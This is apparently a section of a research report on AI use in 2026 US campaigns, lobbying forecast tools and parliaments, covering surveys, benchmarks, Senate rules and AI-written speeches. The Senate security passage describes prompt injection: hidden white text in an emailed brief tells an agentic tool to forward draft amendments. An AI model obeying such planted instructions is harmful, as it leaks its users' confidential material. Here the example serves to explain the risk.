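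False poll results can also do harm when people believe them. Dimock (2026), in *Why 2026 is an unusually tricky year for polls*, warned that a growing number of wholly synthetic surveys were appearing as measures of public opinion. In October, the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted inventing most of its results, according to Ynetnews' *‘It killed us’*. There is no evidence that it used a language model to do so. One of its polls had put Mallory McMorrow, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, at 9%. A strategist who supported McMorrow said several donors cited the poll when they withdrew their money. McMorrow left the race six days after the poll came out, though other polls had also shown her behind.

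### The 2026 midterms as a test

A year before the midterms, Sanders and Schneier (2025) predicted in *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* that one side, probably the Republicans, would do most of the campaigning with AI. They wrote that this side could gain a systematic advantage if AI delivered even part of its promised benefits.

Campaigns and their allies spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, over 90% of it in support of Republicans, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). Democrats nevertheless won both houses of Congress, with 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, according to *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) by the law firm WilmerHale.

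The 2026 midterms are weak evidence on whether AI helps campaigns, because the Republicans had much bigger problems. The Irish Times' *US midterm polls show a blue surge. Can we trust them?* (2026) reported that Trump's approval was in the mid-30s after the attack on Iran and that prices were high. The president's party also usually loses ground in midterms. If AI tools had gained the Republicans one point and everything else had lost them eight, they would have done seven points worse, and the tools would have looked like a failure. If the Democrats had been the heavier users, the tools would have looked like the reason they won.

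The Republicans' position may also have encouraged them to use AI. A campaign that expects to lose has more reason to try something new, especially if it is cheap. If so, heavy AI users would lose more often even if every tool helped a little.

The difference in use was also modest outside advertising. About half of Democratic consultants used AI daily, so the election was a contest between two groups of AI users. Some of the advertisements put opponents inside a Trojan horse or cast them as the Joker, and a Democratic strategist told KPBS that such absurdity may be why the advertisements didn't persuade people. But a campaign could make a bad advertisement whether it had an excellent forecast or none, so the advertisements are weak evidence about its analysis.

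Campaigns may still be keeping some of their most effective uses of language models secret. According to Schneier on Security, the Trump campaign publicly dismissed data-driven campaigning in 2016 while relying heavily on digital advertising and voters' social media data. Outsiders learned the extent of this only later. The extent of campaigns' language-model use in 2026 may not become public until 2027 or later.

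Campaigns had little need of an AI tool to predict the overall result. Campbell judges in *While Democrats are celebrating, pollsters are breathing sighs of relief* that the polls broadly anticipated the Democratic gains, though they underestimated some Democratic Senate candidates. In Texas, late polls ranged from a one-point Republican lead to a seven-point Democratic lead, and the Republican lost by double digits.

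The chatbots' forecasts seem to have depended on those same polls. In *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, Wheeler (2026) asked ten chatbots two weeks before the vote who would win. With access to polls and betting markets, all ten predicted that Democrats would take both houses. Without the polls, six predicted that Republicans would keep the Senate. The test was informal and Wheeler writes a partisan newsletter, but the result fits Pew's finding that models using only their own knowledge overestimated Trump's support.

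A Republican campaign that trusted synthetic respondents like Pew's would have believed that almost all its voters approved of the Iran strikes, when about a third did not. It might then have spent its money on other voters and neglected its own. Early adoption could have lost a campaign votes in this way, though there is no evidence that any campaign made this mistake, and commercial tools may work differently.

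An experiment could separate the effect of a tool from the effect of an unpopular president. A campaign could send two messages to randomly selected voters in the same district, one chosen by synthetic respondents and the other by experienced staff. Surveying voters afterwards would show which message did better. Researchers have already tested AI persuasion in controlled experiments, and one study in *Nature* found that short conversations with chatbots changed voters' views more than political advertisements typically do, according to CBS News. That is better evidence that some AI tools can help campaigns than anything in the midterm results, but it concerns persuading voters, not predicting what they think.

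## Lobbyists and government affairs teams

Lobbyists try to influence what lawmakers and officials do between elections. Some work for hire, and others belong to the government affairs team of a company, trade association or charity. Surveys suggest that most of them now use AI, and that a growing number use it to analyse bills as well as to write. The available surveys don't cover software that forecasts whether a bill will pass, so it isn't known how many lobbyists use it.

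### What a lobbyist needs to know in advance

In New York, Assembly member Clyde Vanel has proposed a ban on dynamic pricing, in which sellers change prices as demand changes. Smith & Moses' *NYS Legislation Tracker* gives the bill a 14% chance of passing and an impact score of 8 out of 10. A supermarket chain's lobbyist would want to know whether to believe the 14%, which members might change their minds, and what the bill would cost with and without a particular amendment.

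Suppose the ban would cost the chain $10 million a year, and an exemption for end-of-day discounts would cut that to $6 million. At a 14% chance of passage, a guaranteed exemption is worth 0.14 × $4 million, or $560,000 a year. If the true chance is 3%, it is worth only $120,000, and the lobbyist might be better off working on another bill.

### How PolicyNote forecasts a bill

PolicyNote is a service from FiscalNote, an American company that sells policy-tracking software. *Bill Forecasts in PolicyNote* (Stowe, 2025) describes two scores for each chamber of a legislature. The first is the chance that a bill will reach the floor, where the whole chamber can vote on it, and the second is the chance that it will pass if it does. A bill with scores of 40% and 90% has a 36% chance of passing that chamber (0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36).

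Before a bill reaches the floor, the forecast depends on the bill's sponsors, timing and committee. After that, it depends on members' past votes and their relationships with one another. The scores change as the bill advances, and a long wait in committee can lower them. The scores come from statistical models of past bills, so they fall outside this report's definition of an AI forecasting system. PolicyNote's AI assistant, which answers questions about what a bill would do, is closer to a chatbot.

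Stowe gives no accuracy figure. The nearest published test is *How Predictable is Your State?* (2018), in which three FiscalNote researchers, Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle, used about a million state bills to predict which ones would reach the floor.

| Information used | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always guess the state's more common outcome) | 68% |
| Title and short description | 73% |
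| Sponsors | 76% |
| Committee and basic facts about the bill | 81% |
| All of the above | 86% |
| All of the above, plus later votes, amendments and committee results | 94% |

A bill's sponsors and committee predicted its outcome better than its title and description, which added only about one percentage point when combined with everything else. The last row is less useful to a lobbyist than it looks because, although a bill's chances are easier to judge once a committee has approved it, there is less time left to change it.

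FiscalNote also claimed over 94% accuracy for an earlier product called Prophecy, according to Above the Law. That figure means little without a baseline. Eidelman and colleagues note that less than 5% of bills introduced in Congress become law, so someone who predicted that every bill would fail would be right more than 95% of the time.

LexisNexis, which sells a rival service called State Net, reports that its forecasts were right more than 80% of the time in 2018. LexisNexis' *Legislative Outlook Forecast* explains that some errors occur because a bill's author never meant to push it forward. A lobbyist who knows the author's staff may have heard this from them. LexisNexis says the forecast also does not use the bill's text.

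The public website 535.fyi provides more information about its accuracy. Its *Track record* (2026) reports tests on five past Congresses in which its forecasts of individual members' votes had 66% to 76% less squared error than predicting the base rate. Its forecasts of whether a bill would become law had only 9% to 13% less. Members' votes are probably easier to predict because most members follow their party. The site had no results for live forecasts when it launched in June 2026, and bills that never get a vote won't count toward those results until the current Congress ends in January 2027.

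FiscalNote announced in February 2026 that it planned to enter political prediction markets. If people trade on bills that its PolicyNote platform covers, customers could compare the platform's forecasts with market prices.

### Forecasts that use a language model

The 14% for the dynamic pricing bill comes partly from a language model. Smith & Moses' *How we score bills* sets out a formula that adds points for nine factors. Software calculates four of them, including the time of year and the number of co-sponsors, from legislative records. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 judges the other five: how well the bill fits the majority's priorities, whether the governor would sign it, outside support, cost and organised opposition.

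A hypothetical Assembly bill is in an ordinary committee in February, with few co-sponsors and no matching bill in the Senate. It could get 12 points for timing, 2 for its sponsors, 2 for support in the other chamber and −4 for its path through committee, for a total of 12. If GPT-6.1's five scores add up to 2, the bill's chance of passing is 14%.

But those five scores can add up to anything from −40 to 40, so the total could be anywhere from −28 to 52. The formula turns negative totals into 0% and limits most bills in committee to 35%, so the model's scores alone could move this bill from the bottom of the possible range to the top. Smith & Moses publish the whole formula but no record of how often bills with a 14% score become law.

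*GPS-Bench* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models predict which laws and other policy measures concerning AI will pass. It scores them by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on measures that passed and measures that failed, so always predicting failure scores only 0.5. A model given only a measure's text scored 0.80, below the 0.86 scored by a simple rule based only on where the measure came from. Adding the events that led up to the measure raised the model's score to 0.89.

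These scores are weak evidence of how well current models perform. Le and colleagues mainly used a version of GPT-3.5 whose training data ended in 2021, because a newer model's training data might include the outcomes. They also found only three clear failures recent enough for a stricter test. They have saved 68 predictions about pending measures to score after Congress adjourns in January, which should provide better evidence.

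### Who can be moved, and what an amendment would cost

A lobbyist looking for allies needs to know who else a bill would affect. In *GPS-Bench*, a model without special training scored 0.39 out of 1 at picking the affected groups from a list of 34, and 0.77 at judging whether a measure would help or harm a group. The second task is easier because it has only two possible answers. A small model trained on past cases scored 0.62 on the first task.

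Le and colleagues also had language models play companies and governments. In a simulation of the 2022 American restrictions on chip exports to China, the agent playing US chipmakers offered data on China's ability to replace American chips in return for legal protection and faster licences. The agent playing the US government, which had favoured tighter limits when acting alone, then agreed to adjust them instead. A lobbyist could use such a simulation to rehearse a pitch.

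The results depend heavily on the instructions, though. None of 77 simulated coalitions included both American and Chinese participants, but 37 of 72 did after the researchers told the agents to reach across that divide. Someone hoping to find an unlikely ally could produce a simulated one just by asking for it. The simulations don't show that a real official would change position.

The cost of an amendment depends on facts about the client that bill trackers don't contain, such as how much bread a supermarket discounts at closing time. FiscalNote now lets customers connect its policy data to their own AI agents, which could combine it with those facts. FiscalNote says the first large customers include the telecoms company Lumen Technologies and ICE Data Services, part of the group that owns the New York Stock Exchange. Mantic's regulatory scenarios for a large American company serve a similar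 need. No known test measures how accurately any of these products estimates the cost of an amendment.

### What the surveys measured

*The 2025 State of Government Affairs* (FiscalNote, 2025) and *The 2026 State of Government Affairs Report* (FiscalNote, 2026) report how government affairs professionals say they use AI. Avoq (2026), a Washington communications and lobbying firm, commissioned a survey of "policy insiders". Dubner's *(Gen)AI Adoption in Corporate Affairs & Communications* (BCG, 2026) covers corporate affairs leaders, whose teams often handle the press as well as government.

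| Survey | Who paid | Who answered | Separates analysis from drafting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiscalNote, 2025 | FiscalNote | Nearly 1,000 government affairs professionals | Yes |
| FiscalNote, 2026 | FiscalNote | 181 government affairs professionals | Yes |
| Avoq, 2026 | Avoq | A panel of Washington insiders, size not given | Not in its 96% figure |
| Dubner, 2026 | BCG | More than 200 leaders at large companies | No |

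FiscalNote's surveys are the most useful because they measure AI use by task. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of respondents using AI to analyse and summarise bills rose from 30% to 54%. The share using it to understand the impact of new legislation, the clearest analytical use on the list, rose from 18% to 33%, and the share using it to brainstorm rose from 29% to 57%.

Some of that increase probably comes from a change in who answered. The share of respondents who worked mainly on state government rose from 24% in 2025 to 63% in 2026. The share following more than 20 issues fell from 48% to 29%, while the share using legislative trackers rose from 40% to 73%. A profession is unlikely to change that much in a year. If the second survey reached more people who already pay for trackers, it would also have reached more people with AI built into their software.

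In FiscalNote's 2025 survey, only 11% of respondents said they didn't use AI tools, but just 34% chose generative AI when asked which tools they used to do their jobs. Some may have counted AI features inside other products as AI tools, and others may use a chatbot too rarely to list it.

Avoq found that 96% of its insiders use AI "personally or professionally", which would include people who use it only outside work. The insiders also include policymakers, so the figure doesn't describe lobbyists alone. Avoq also found that Republicans were more willing than Democrats to rely on AI for research and for summarising documents, which is consistent with the partisan gap among campaign consultants.

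Dubner's results are less favorable. Only 31% of leaders said they were expanding AI beyond trials and starting to get real value from it, and one of more than 200 respondents reported a full transformation. In 2025, 82% spent less than a tenth of their budget on AI or nothing. BCG again stands to gain if companies think they are behind. Dubner lists predictive modelling and audience simulation as possible uses but doesn't report how many teams have tried them.

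Lobbyists' use of purpose-built tools therefore can't be measured at present. FiscalNote has the data to estimate part of it but has released only fragments. The company reported that customers created a custom summary of a bill's impact on their organisation in 34% of search sessions, which is good evidence of analytical use. It also reported a 252% increase in the share of customers using PolicyNote every week, but not the starting share, so the rise could have been from 2% to 7% or from 20% to 70%. It did not report how often customers look at the bill forecasts.

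Customers don't appear to be rushing to buy from FiscalNote. The company's revenue fell to $18.7 million in the third quarter of 2026 from $22.4 million a year earlier, according to finanzen.at's *FiscalNote A gewährte Anlegern Blick in die Bücher* (2026). FiscalNote (2026) reported net revenue retention, which compares what existing customers spend with what they spent before, of 89% in the first quarter and 98% in the second. Customers may be cutting costs, moving to rivals or using general chatbots instead.

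### Lobbying about AI

Many of the best-known figures on AI and lobbying measure lobbying about AI, not lobbyists' use of AI tools. About one in four federal lobbyists in the United States worked on AI issues in 2025, according to Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026), which draws on a report by the campaign group Public Citizen. The number of lobbyists citing data centres in their filings rose from 78 in 2023 to 406 in 2025. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

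Lobbyists can work on AI policy without using AI tools, so these figures can't show whether the profession has adopted them. They do show who can afford to lobby. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that 91 of the 100 organisations with the most AI lobbyists were corporations or corporate trade groups. Public Citizen campaigns against corporate influence, but it took its data from official disclosures.

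### What lobbyists say about their own work

In *AI in lobbying* (Cnockaert, 2026), Canadian lobbyists describe how they use AI. Muhammad Ali of Crestview Strategy mainly uses it for research, such as summarising what a politician has said about an issue over time. This can help identify who might be persuadable, but Ali stresses that lobbyists must "triple check" the results and adapt their arguments to the listener.

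Rob LeForte, president of First Lake Solutions, lets AI inform research but doesn't let it do a lobbyist's work. LeForte points out that much of what lobbyists learn about politicians and their staff comes from meetings and never appears online. Christian von Donat of Impact Public Affairs says that some firms are "all in" and considering their own software, while others don't use AI at all. Von Donat places Impact between the two and doesn't personally use ChatGPT.

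Lobbyists sell relationships and judgement, so they have a reason to say that AI can't replace either. But LeForte also has a practical point, because a model can't use a private conversation that nobody has recorded. Soon after ChatGPT's release, a lobbyist in Bloomberg Government's *Lobbyists Flirt with AI While Remaining Cautious of its Promises* said that nothing could replace walking into a room and reading the audience. Lobbyists still make much the same argument, although the tools have improved enormously since then.

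*Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023) warned that firms would have an incentive to reduce human oversight of AI-written messages to regulators and congressional staff. None of the Canadian lobbyists describes doing this, though few would admit it to a reporter. Canada's lobbying commissioner, Nancy Bélanger, told Cnockaert that AI often confuses the federal lobbying rules with those of other jurisdictions. The lobbyists' code of conduct still requires them to take reasonable steps not to mislead anyone with the data they share.

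### Large companies, small groups and Europe

Chris Moffatt Armes, who founded the Canadian tracking service PoliTraQ, expects AI to help non-profits, small teams and people working alone. They can search government records by meaning instead of trying one keyword after another. This is plausible, since a charity with one policy officer may gain more from saving a day's reading than a company with twenty. But Armes sells such a service, and no survey has tested the claim.

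FiscalNote published no breakdown of AI use by type of organisation in 2025, although it had enough respondents for a rough comparison between corporations and non-profits. Of its respondents, 64% worked for corporations and 11%, or roughly 100 people, worked for non-profits.

The Jersey Vindicator, a non-profit newsroom, offers free predictions for New Jersey bills in *Call it will this NJ bill become a law*. Insight Engine, a service for advocates, reserves its forecasts for paying "Pro" subscribers, according to its *Legislative forecasts explained*. For many bills, a small group needs neither service. It can start from the fact that 85% of state bills fail, as BillTrack50's *How to Tell if a Bill Will Pass* advises.

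Acting on a forecast takes more resources than obtaining one. If a charity and a supermarket chain both learn that a bill's chances of passing have risen to 50%, the chain can assign five lobbyists to it the next morning, while the charity's only policy officer may have to drop other work. Equal access to forecasts could therefore still help the better-funded side more, though none of the surveys tests this.

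No known survey covers AI use among lobbyists in Brussels or London. In FiscalNote's 2025 survey, 23% of respondents used software that monitors EU policy, but the question didn't cover whether that software included AI. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) uses language models to simulate votes there, but it is unknown whether any Brussels lobbyist pays for such a tool.

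## Legislatures

In 2026, 88% of parliaments reported using AI, according to preliminary figures in *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026) by the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the worldwide organisation of national parliaments. They mostly report using it for drafting, searching, translating and transcribing. Some members also read out chatbot-written speeches, usually without saying so. The two main surveys of parliaments have no questions about forecasts or scenarios, so they can't show how many legislatures use language models for either.

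### What the 88% counts

The rate seems to have nearly tripled, from 10% in 2020 to 29% in IPU's *World e-Parliament Report 2024*, for which 115 parliaments and chambers answered questions between October 2023 and January 2024.

Part of that increase probably comes from a new question. The 2024 report covered AI in parliaments' internal processes, and found that 20% of parliaments used it to transcribe debates, 15% for cybersecurity, 10% for translation and 3% for drafting bills. The *World e-Parliament Survey* (2025), the IPU questionnaire behind the 88%, has separate questions about use by the institution, ad hoc use by members and ad hoc use by staff. The IPU hasn't explained how it combined the answers. If one yes is enough, a parliament counts even if the person filling in the form knows of only one member who uses ChatGPT.

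IT staff often fill in the questionnaire, which takes five to ten hours. They may not know what members do on their own phones, so the 88% could be too low. But parliaments too short-staffed to complete the questionnaire probably also use AI less, which would make the figure too high.

The IPU's secretary general, Chungong (2025), wrote to national parliaments that the full report would come out in October 2026. No published version had turned up by early December. The report should be more useful than the 88% figure because the questionnaire also covers whether parliaments use AI for legislative research, regulatory impact analysis and committee briefings, and whether each tool is a pilot or in regular use.

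IPU's *From vision to action* (2026) reports a poll of parliamentary officials at a conference in Kuala Lumpur in November 2025. Most placed themselves in the early stages of AI adoption, such as using AI informally without a policy, and none claimed to have reached advanced practice. One delegate complained that administrative staff had done a lot of work but that there was "just no communication" with the politicians.

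### What European parliaments use AI for

COSAC (2026), a conference of the EU affairs committees of European parliaments, asked the stricter question of whether a parliament had itself developed or adopted any AI tools. Of the 36 parliaments and chambers that replied, 27 (75%) had. Fifteen used outside products, ten had built their own and two had done both. Four others were considering AI, and five had no plans to use it.

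That 75% is higher than the OECD's 2025 figure of 52% for large enterprises, so parliaments as institutions don't appear slow to adopt AI. But a parliament that uses AI only to transcribe debates counts the same as one that uses it to analyse every bill. Thirty respondents told COSAC what they used their tools for, and they could give more than one answer.

| Purpose of the AI tools | Parliaments and chambers |
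|---|---|
| Drafting or summarising documents | 18 |
| Research or finding information | 16 |
| Translation | 14 |
| Transcription | 11 |
| Analysing legislative proposals | 5 |
| Tracking EU legislation | 2 |
| Managing letters from citizens | 0 |

Transcription wasn't one of the listed answers. The 11 respondents added it themselves, so the true number is probably higher.

The five that use AI to analyse legislative proposals are both Belgian chambers, the French and Italian senates and the Maltese parliament. Much of what other parliaments described as legislative work is sorting. The French National Assembly, for example, uses AI to classify amendments. Sorting 3,000 budget amendments by article could save clerks days of work, but it wouldn't show whether a new tax will raise as much as the minister claims.

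Parliaments often get their analysis from the government. When an EU proposal is especially complex or important, 29 of COSAC's respondents ask their government for explanatory material, while 21 consult outside experts. A parliament that relies on ministers for analysis may struggle to see where that analysis is too favourable to them. If committee staff could use a language model to check an official impact assessment against published data, they would depend less on ministers. This may be the largest benefit AI could offer parliaments, but few report using it this way.

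Accuracy was the most common worry, chosen by 26 of 33 respondents, followed by data protection and legal or ethical concerns (22) and budgets (16). The lower house of the Czech parliament wrote of "serious concerns about the reliability of the responses obtained". Italy's Senate also worried that people could use AI to obstruct proceedings. A small party could, for instance, generate thousands of plausible amendments overnight to delay a bill.

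Most parliaments reported that AI saved time, though Denmark's parliament said its tools were too new to judge. Eighteen parliaments had given AI training only to their staff, and seven had also trained members.

### The US Senate's rules

The US Senate has expanded access to chatbots in stages. In 2023, its Sergeant at Arms, whose office oversees cybersecurity, allowed staff to use ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing chat for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. For example, staff could ask ChatGPT to explain how tariffs work, but not to find weaknesses in a senator's unpublished amendment.

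In October 2025, the Senate introduced two risk tiers, Tier 1 for tools used with non-sensitive data and Tier 2 for tools used with official Senate data. In March 2026, it approved the first Tier 2 tools, which were Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Copilot was already part of the Senate's office software, and each employee could also get a free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT. The notice to staff suggested using Copilot for "research and analysis" as well as drafting.

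Agentic tools such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code were still off limits in the Senate in September 2026, according to NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*. The approved chatbots can't open Senate drives, shared folders or email on their own. To compare a 900-page defence bill with last year's, a staffer has to give the chatbot the text and keep asking questions. An agentic tool could open both versions, follow every reference to older laws and return a table of the changes while she does something else.

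The House of Representatives may be more permissive. An anonymous staffer told NPR that House rules allow tools from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for specific uses. That is one person's account, and it doesn't establish whether any of the tools are agentic. Neither chamber publishes a list of approved tools. Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a non-profit that helps legislatures use technology, told FedScoop that this makes it hard to compare Congress with executive agencies.

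There is even less evidence about state legislatures. In *From Shadow to Institutional AI* (Rey, 2026), Caitlin McNally of the POPVOX Foundation described the national summit of state legislatures in July 2026. Several national parliaments have started to govern the use of AI in lawmaking, but McNally had not seen states do the same. One speaker, Mark Egge, argued that blanket requirements for human review were becoming outdated and that the amount of review should depend on the stakes. McNally's account is one person's impression of one conference, and it doesn't show how many state legislators use chatbots.

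### Whether security justifies the limits

A spokesperson for the Senate committee that oversees the Sergeant at Arms told NPR that the rules protect the Senate's data, which has constitutional protection. Officials at an Inter-Parliamentary Union meeting in Rome in May 2026 named several new risks from agentic tools, including prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an AI tool in text it will read.

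For example, a company could email a senator's office a policy brief that contains an instruction, in white text on a white page, to forward any draft amendments on the subject. A person wouldn't see the instruction, but an agentic tool with access to the office's email and files might follow it. A chatbot given only the brief would have no drafts to send.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech industry policy group Chamber of Progress, told NPR that security is often a pretext for slow adoption. He said large companies hold plenty of sensitive customer data and use these tools successfully. The comparison is reasonable but incomplete, because a senator can't restore a whistleblower's anonymity after a leak the way a bank can compensate its customers. Kovacevich's group also represents an industry that would like to sell to Congress.

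Daniel Schuman directs the American Governance Institute, a non-partisan think tank. He accepts that data leaks are a significant risk but doesn't think they are the best explanation for the delay in approving tools. The Sergeant at Arms would get the blame if an approved tool leaked data, and so has an incentive to go slowly. Schuman thinks Senate leaders could speed up approval by asking for it.

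Both explanations could be true. The Senate could also reduce the risk by limiting agentic tools to public documents, such as bills, hearing transcripts and official statistics, rather than barring them altogether. That would cover much of the research for a hearing. An anonymous Senate staffer told NPR that the chamber was vetting advanced tools for specific uses but gave no timeline.

### Use outside the official systems

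Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, said in September 2026 that his office has an AI "staffer" named Albert. He said it is great for research and that he would use it more if Senate rules allowed. His office didn't tell NPR what Albert runs on or whether it complies with the rules, so it could be an approved chatbot with a nickname.

Members of Congress and their staff use chatbots to write speeches, sort constituents' mail, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). Preparing hearing questions can be an analytical use, for example when a model finds conflicting statements in a company's past testimony and so helps determine what the witness must answer under oath.

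At the Rome meeting, officials from 23 parliaments reported that staff and members often use AI without declaring it, a practice known as shadow use, and that some members buy their own tools, which can leave parliaments with unplanned procurement duties. Several parliaments had found that offering an approved alternative worked better than banning other tools. The IPU therefore treats shadow use mainly as a sign that the official tools aren't good enough.

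Members can also be far ahead of their own administration in using AI. In September 2025, Canada's House of Commons was "at this early stage" of its work with AI, according to one of the officials responsible for that work (Lindia, 2025, *The AI journey of the House of Commons of Canada*). Within a few months, AI appeared to be writing up to a fifth of what Canadian MPs said in the chamber.

### How much parliamentary speech comes from AI

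The Economist's *AI-written speeches are taking over politics* analysed several English-speaking legislatures in September 2026 and estimated that AI drafted about one in ten words in Britain's parliamentary debates, up from almost none in 2024. Canadian and Australian MPs used AI the most, at three times the British rate, while the US Senate and New Zealand's House used it the least. CityNews' *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (2026) gives a figure of up to 20% for Canada in late 2025.

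Three times the British rate would be 30%, not 20%, but the figures may cover different periods. The British share was rising, so it could have been about 7% in late 2025, and three times that is roughly 20%.

The Economist used Pangram, a detector trained to distinguish human writing from AI writing, to check contributions of more than 100 words in Hansard, the official record of debates. Short remarks such as "I thank the minister for that answer" are hard to classify because a person and a chatbot would write them in the same way.

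Smith (2026), a journalist who covers the Canadian Parliament, writes in *MPs increasingly relying on digital asbestos* that the Canadian figure seemed high at first. ("Digital asbestos" is Smith's term for AI.) AI detectors make mistakes, and Canadian MPs recite so many talking points from their leaders' offices that their speeches might sound AI-generated even when they aren't.

The Economist's data largely answers this objection. Pangram flags hardly any speeches from before ChatGPT's release, when MPs were already reciting talking points. Pangram's maker advertises one false positive in 24,000 texts, and University of Chicago researchers found an error rate close to zero on longer texts.

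People who read a lot of chatbot text may start to write like it, though, and older speeches can't rule out errors from this. One British MP denied using AI at work, although a quarter of his speeches looked AI-written. He added that he and his assistant had a running joke about AI-sounding prose.

An MP may also sincerely deny using AI and be wrong, because someone else may have written the speech. Smith points out that Canadian backbenchers can get speeches on certain bills from civil servants. Some of the AI text in Canada's debates could therefore have come from a party office or a government department, and detection doesn't show which. The true share of AI text could also be higher than the estimates, because well-edited AI text can escape detection.

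Others have also checked legislative records for AI-written text. Gillham's *Likely AI Language Surged Across the Congressional Record* (2026) used a detector that his own company sells. *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, by the blogger Decker, separated floor speeches from "extensions of remarks", which members add to the record without reading them out. Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* reports that researchers trained detectors on thousands of political motions and applied them to Swedish ones.

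| Text | What the study counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| British debates, 2026 | Words drafted by AI | 10% | The Economist |
| Canadian House of Commons, late 2025 | Speech flagged as AI | Up to 20% | CityNews |
| US Congress, 2025 | Remarks that are likely AI | 8.4% | Gillham |
| US Congress, January to mid-August 2026 | Remarks that are likely AI | 12.2% | Gillham |
| US Congress, floor speeches | Written largely by AI | About 3% | Decker |
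| US Congress, extensions of remarks | Written largely by AI | 26% | Decker |
| Swedish motions, last session | Motions with some AI-assisted text | Almost 10% | Chalmers |

These shares aren't comparable, because a motion with one AI-written paragraph counts toward the Swedish share but wouldn't count as "largely" AI in Decker's study. Gillham's two figures use the same method, so the rise between them is more informative than either figure alone.

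None of the Swedish motions disclosed that AI had helped to write them. Holyrood's *AI use is on the up by MPs* (2026) reports that researchers who studied British motions also found no disclosures and estimated that AI use had quadrupled in four years. MPs have a reason not to disclose it, because British voters polled for The Economist strongly disapproved of politicians using AI to write, especially in speeches.

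Decker found more AI use in the House than in the Senate, even after allowing for House members being younger and submitting more extensions of remarks. The House's apparently looser rules could explain the gap, as could senators' larger staffs. Britain offers some support for the staffing explanation, because ministers and party leaders, who have better speechwriting teams, rarely gave speeches that looked AI-written. Many of the heaviest users were MPs first elected in 2024. Sarah Hall, a Labour MP who uses AI for speeches, said that each half hour saved could go to constituents.

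### Why a drafted speech is not analysis

AI-written speeches are good evidence of general use, but they provide little evidence about analytical use. For example, if an MP had already decided to vote against a bill on dental care and asked a chatbot to write the speech, the detector would flag it, although the model played no part in the decision. The detector would find nothing if another MP asked a model what happened when other countries changed how they pay dentists, changed her mind about the bill, and wrote her own speech.

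Many of the texts in these studies don't involve a decision. Decker found the most AI in extensions of remarks, which often contain congratulations and commendations. A member who uses a chatbot to write a message congratulating a high school on its centenary hasn't delegated any judgement about policy.

Interviews provide some evidence that legislators use AI for research. When CityNews asked Canadian MPs about The Economist's findings, the Conservatives Sandra Cobena and Luc Berthold called AI useful for research. Their colleague Scott Reid had used it that day during question period to ask which House rules a loud heckler was breaking, so that he could tell the clerk. Ben Carr, a Liberal, doesn't use AI but sees nothing wrong with using it to collect one's thoughts.

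A few months earlier, an MP had photographed a Conservative motion, asked an AI tool for an opinion on it and read the answer to the House, according to openparliament.ca (2026). The MP had already complained of being bored by Conservative rhetoric, so probably read out the answer to score a point. A survey on whether members use AI to assess motions could still count this as use.

Drafting can nevertheless have more influence in a parliament than in a company, because the chamber votes on an amendment's wording, whereas polishing a hedge fund's letter to investors doesn't change its trades. The Economist cites a separate analysis that found AI text in a third of the laws proposed in Norway's parliament. If a chatbot drafts an exemption for firms with fewer than 50 employees and nobody questions the number, its output has helped determine which firms must obey the law. That would be decision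 use without any forecasting or analysis. Proving it would require the office's drafts and its exchange with the chatbot.

Mass-produced drafts can also create work for the people who check them. Gillham cites a Politico report that requests shaped by AI were causing problems for the House's legislative drafting office.

### Parliaments' own platforms

Some parliaments are building alternatives to public chatbots. In July 2026, the European Parliament was about to introduce a platform with secure access to ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Mistral Small, according to *‘Parliament has not been immune to AI slop’* (Collins, 2026). The last three are open models, which an organisation can run on its own computers.

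Offering several models also protects a parliament from depending on one supplier. One of the parliaments at the Rome meeting had lost access to a commercial model with little warning. The European Parliament began its first generative AI project with one employee and a four-digit budget, the IPU reports. There are no usage figures for the new platform yet. It gives staff general-purpose models, which could support analysis but weren't built specifically for it.

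The National Assembly of Mauritius set up rules before it built a portal that works from its own parliamentary records. Rey considers this close to what the POPVOX Foundation calls "institutional AI". The practical advantage is clear enough, since a system with the parliament's records can look up which committee has a bill, while a public chatbot may guess. Rey's article appeared in the foundation's newsletter, so its praise for the foundation's idea isn't independent.

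Chile's Chamber of Deputies requires every institutional document to carry a colour-coded label showing how much AI contributed. Nobody can cite a fully automated document as an official source, regardless of its quality. If staff label their work honestly, the labels will also provide better data on AI use than a detector could.

Spain's Senate assessed itself with an Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) framework and found that impressive technical achievements could conceal gaps in governance, according to the IPU.

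### Forecasts and scenarios

Debates about bills are full of predictions, even if nobody gives a probability. A minister who promises that a subsidy will produce 50,000 new homes by 2029 is making a forecast. A committee could ask an AI forecasting system how likely that result would be if the bill passed and if it failed. If the answers were 40% and 30%, the bill would raise the estimated probability by ten percentage points, and members could decide whether that was worth the money.

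Those ten points would be harder to check than most tournament forecasts. If the bill passes, nobody will find out how many homes would have been built without it, so only the 40% forecast can be scored. A hedge fund that asks whether a central bank will cut interest rates doesn't have this problem. The committee might still benefit from seeing the system's reasons, such as a shortage of builders that the minister hadn't mentioned.

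COSAC's report describes no use of AI for forecasts or scenarios. The IPU's questionnaire lists 19 kinds of AI tool but includes neither. A parliament with a forecasting system would have to report it under something like "regulatory impact analysis" or mention it in a written answer, so it could be absent from even the full 2026 report. The British government has used Mantic's forecasts, but there is no sign that Parliament saw them.

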